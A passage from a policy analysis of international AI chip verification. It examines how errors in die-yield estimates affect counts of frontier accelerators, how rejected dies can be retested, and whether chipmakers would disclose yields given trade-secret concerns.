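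Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each accelerator uses one die, 315,000 dies would be about 1.6% of that stock. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of a proposed US–China agreement, gives a figure of 98.5% for chip tracking. A 1.5% shortfall on today's stock would be about 303,000 chips, close to the 315,000 above.

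This gap is a small share of the world's chips, but it is large compared with what a violation might require. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. If the work divided perfectly, 1% of the gap, or 3,150 H100s, would reach it in about four days. The gap also matters for rules on running existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so one proposed check on chip use gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant clusters.

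The gap is less alarming than these comparisons suggest, for two reasons. Unrecorded dies can't compute until someone packages them with memory, so if inspectors track packaging and memory closely, an error in die yield needn't become an equal number of hidden accelerators. The gap is also smaller than an existing one, as Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips have no known owner.

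But errors in yield estimates can accumulate. If regulators underestimated yield by five points every year, their count would be off by 1.26 million dies after four years. If the errors were independent and as likely to be high as low, they would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 630,000 dies. A faulty definition of yield is therefore worse than a noisy measurement, because it shifts the count in the same direction every year.

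Nuclear inspectors also work with imperfect counts. Baker notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency designs its safeguards to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, and that the known diversions from safeguarded sites were far smaller. A chip agreement could likewise set a threshold for how many missing dies would matter, which would determine the accuracy needed. To keep the uncertainty on 100,000 wafers below 10,000 dies, regulators would have to know the yield to within 0.16 percentage points, and no outside estimate comes close to that accuracy.

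Retesting rejects can find errors that modelling can't. If the recorded yield is 75% and the true yield is 80%, one in five of the recorded rejects actually works, so a random sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including a good die. If the recorded yield were 79.5% instead, a 95% chance would take about 120 rejects. Finding a good die would reveal an error, but measuring its size would take a larger sample. The method works only if the factory keeps all its rejects, inspectors choose the sample and everyone agrees on the pass mark. Dies that narrowly miss a speed target would cause the most arguments.

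### Whether makers would share their yields

Chipmakers have objected to sharing much less than this. The US government required companies applying for factory subsidies under the CHIPS Act to submit their expected wafer yields and details of capacity and prices. Tom's Hardware's *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable* reports that South Korean companies saw this as a threat to their trade secrets.

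Their objection is reasonable, because yield reveals costs. At $17,500 a wafer and 63 dies per wafer, a good reference die costs about $355 at a yield of 78% and $463 at 60%. A competitor who knew the yield could estimate how far the maker could cut its price. Wafer maps are even more sensitive, because they show where a process is weak. Governments might object too. The United States could use a reliable yield figure for Huawei's accelerators to judge how well its controls on chipmaking equipment were working.

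But governments already hold such data and have ways to protect it. NIST's *Handling of Confidential Information* explains that US officials who disclose an applicant's trade secrets can go to prison, that subsidy applications are exempt from public-records requests, and that only staff and contractors who need the material can see it. These protections would probably reassure an American company more than a Korean or Chinese one, because the subsidy office may share the data with the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence. An agreement led by the United States and China would also have to give a rival government some access.

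Chip factories also have some experience of reporting to regulators. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a US export rule that put extra duties on factories and packaging companies, so that regulators could see which chips needed a licence without relying on what customers told the factory. The rule is a useful precedent for reporting, but yield reveals more about a factory than the capabilities of its chips do.

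Baker finds a stronger precedent in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and states let inspectors work close to sensitive information. But they did so because they considered nuclear weapons an urgent threat, and Baker thinks they are currently less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI. A manufacturing method is also a different kind of secret from the location of a base, because a competitor can copy it.

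A more practical response is to share less information. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each country could send a few experts, working under strict security, to evaluate chip designs. A similar team could check yields inside the factory and report only whether the maker had stayed within its quota. Publishing totals wouldn't keep the yield secret, because anyone who knew the number of wafers and good dies could calculate it.

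The objection applies most to yearly adjustments and die counts, which depend on current yields for each product. A quota based on mature yield could use one agreed figure for all large dies on a node, so no company would have to reveal its own. If makers refused even to discuss that figure, regulators could still enforce a fixed wafer quota without any yield data, but they would have to let output rise as yields improved.
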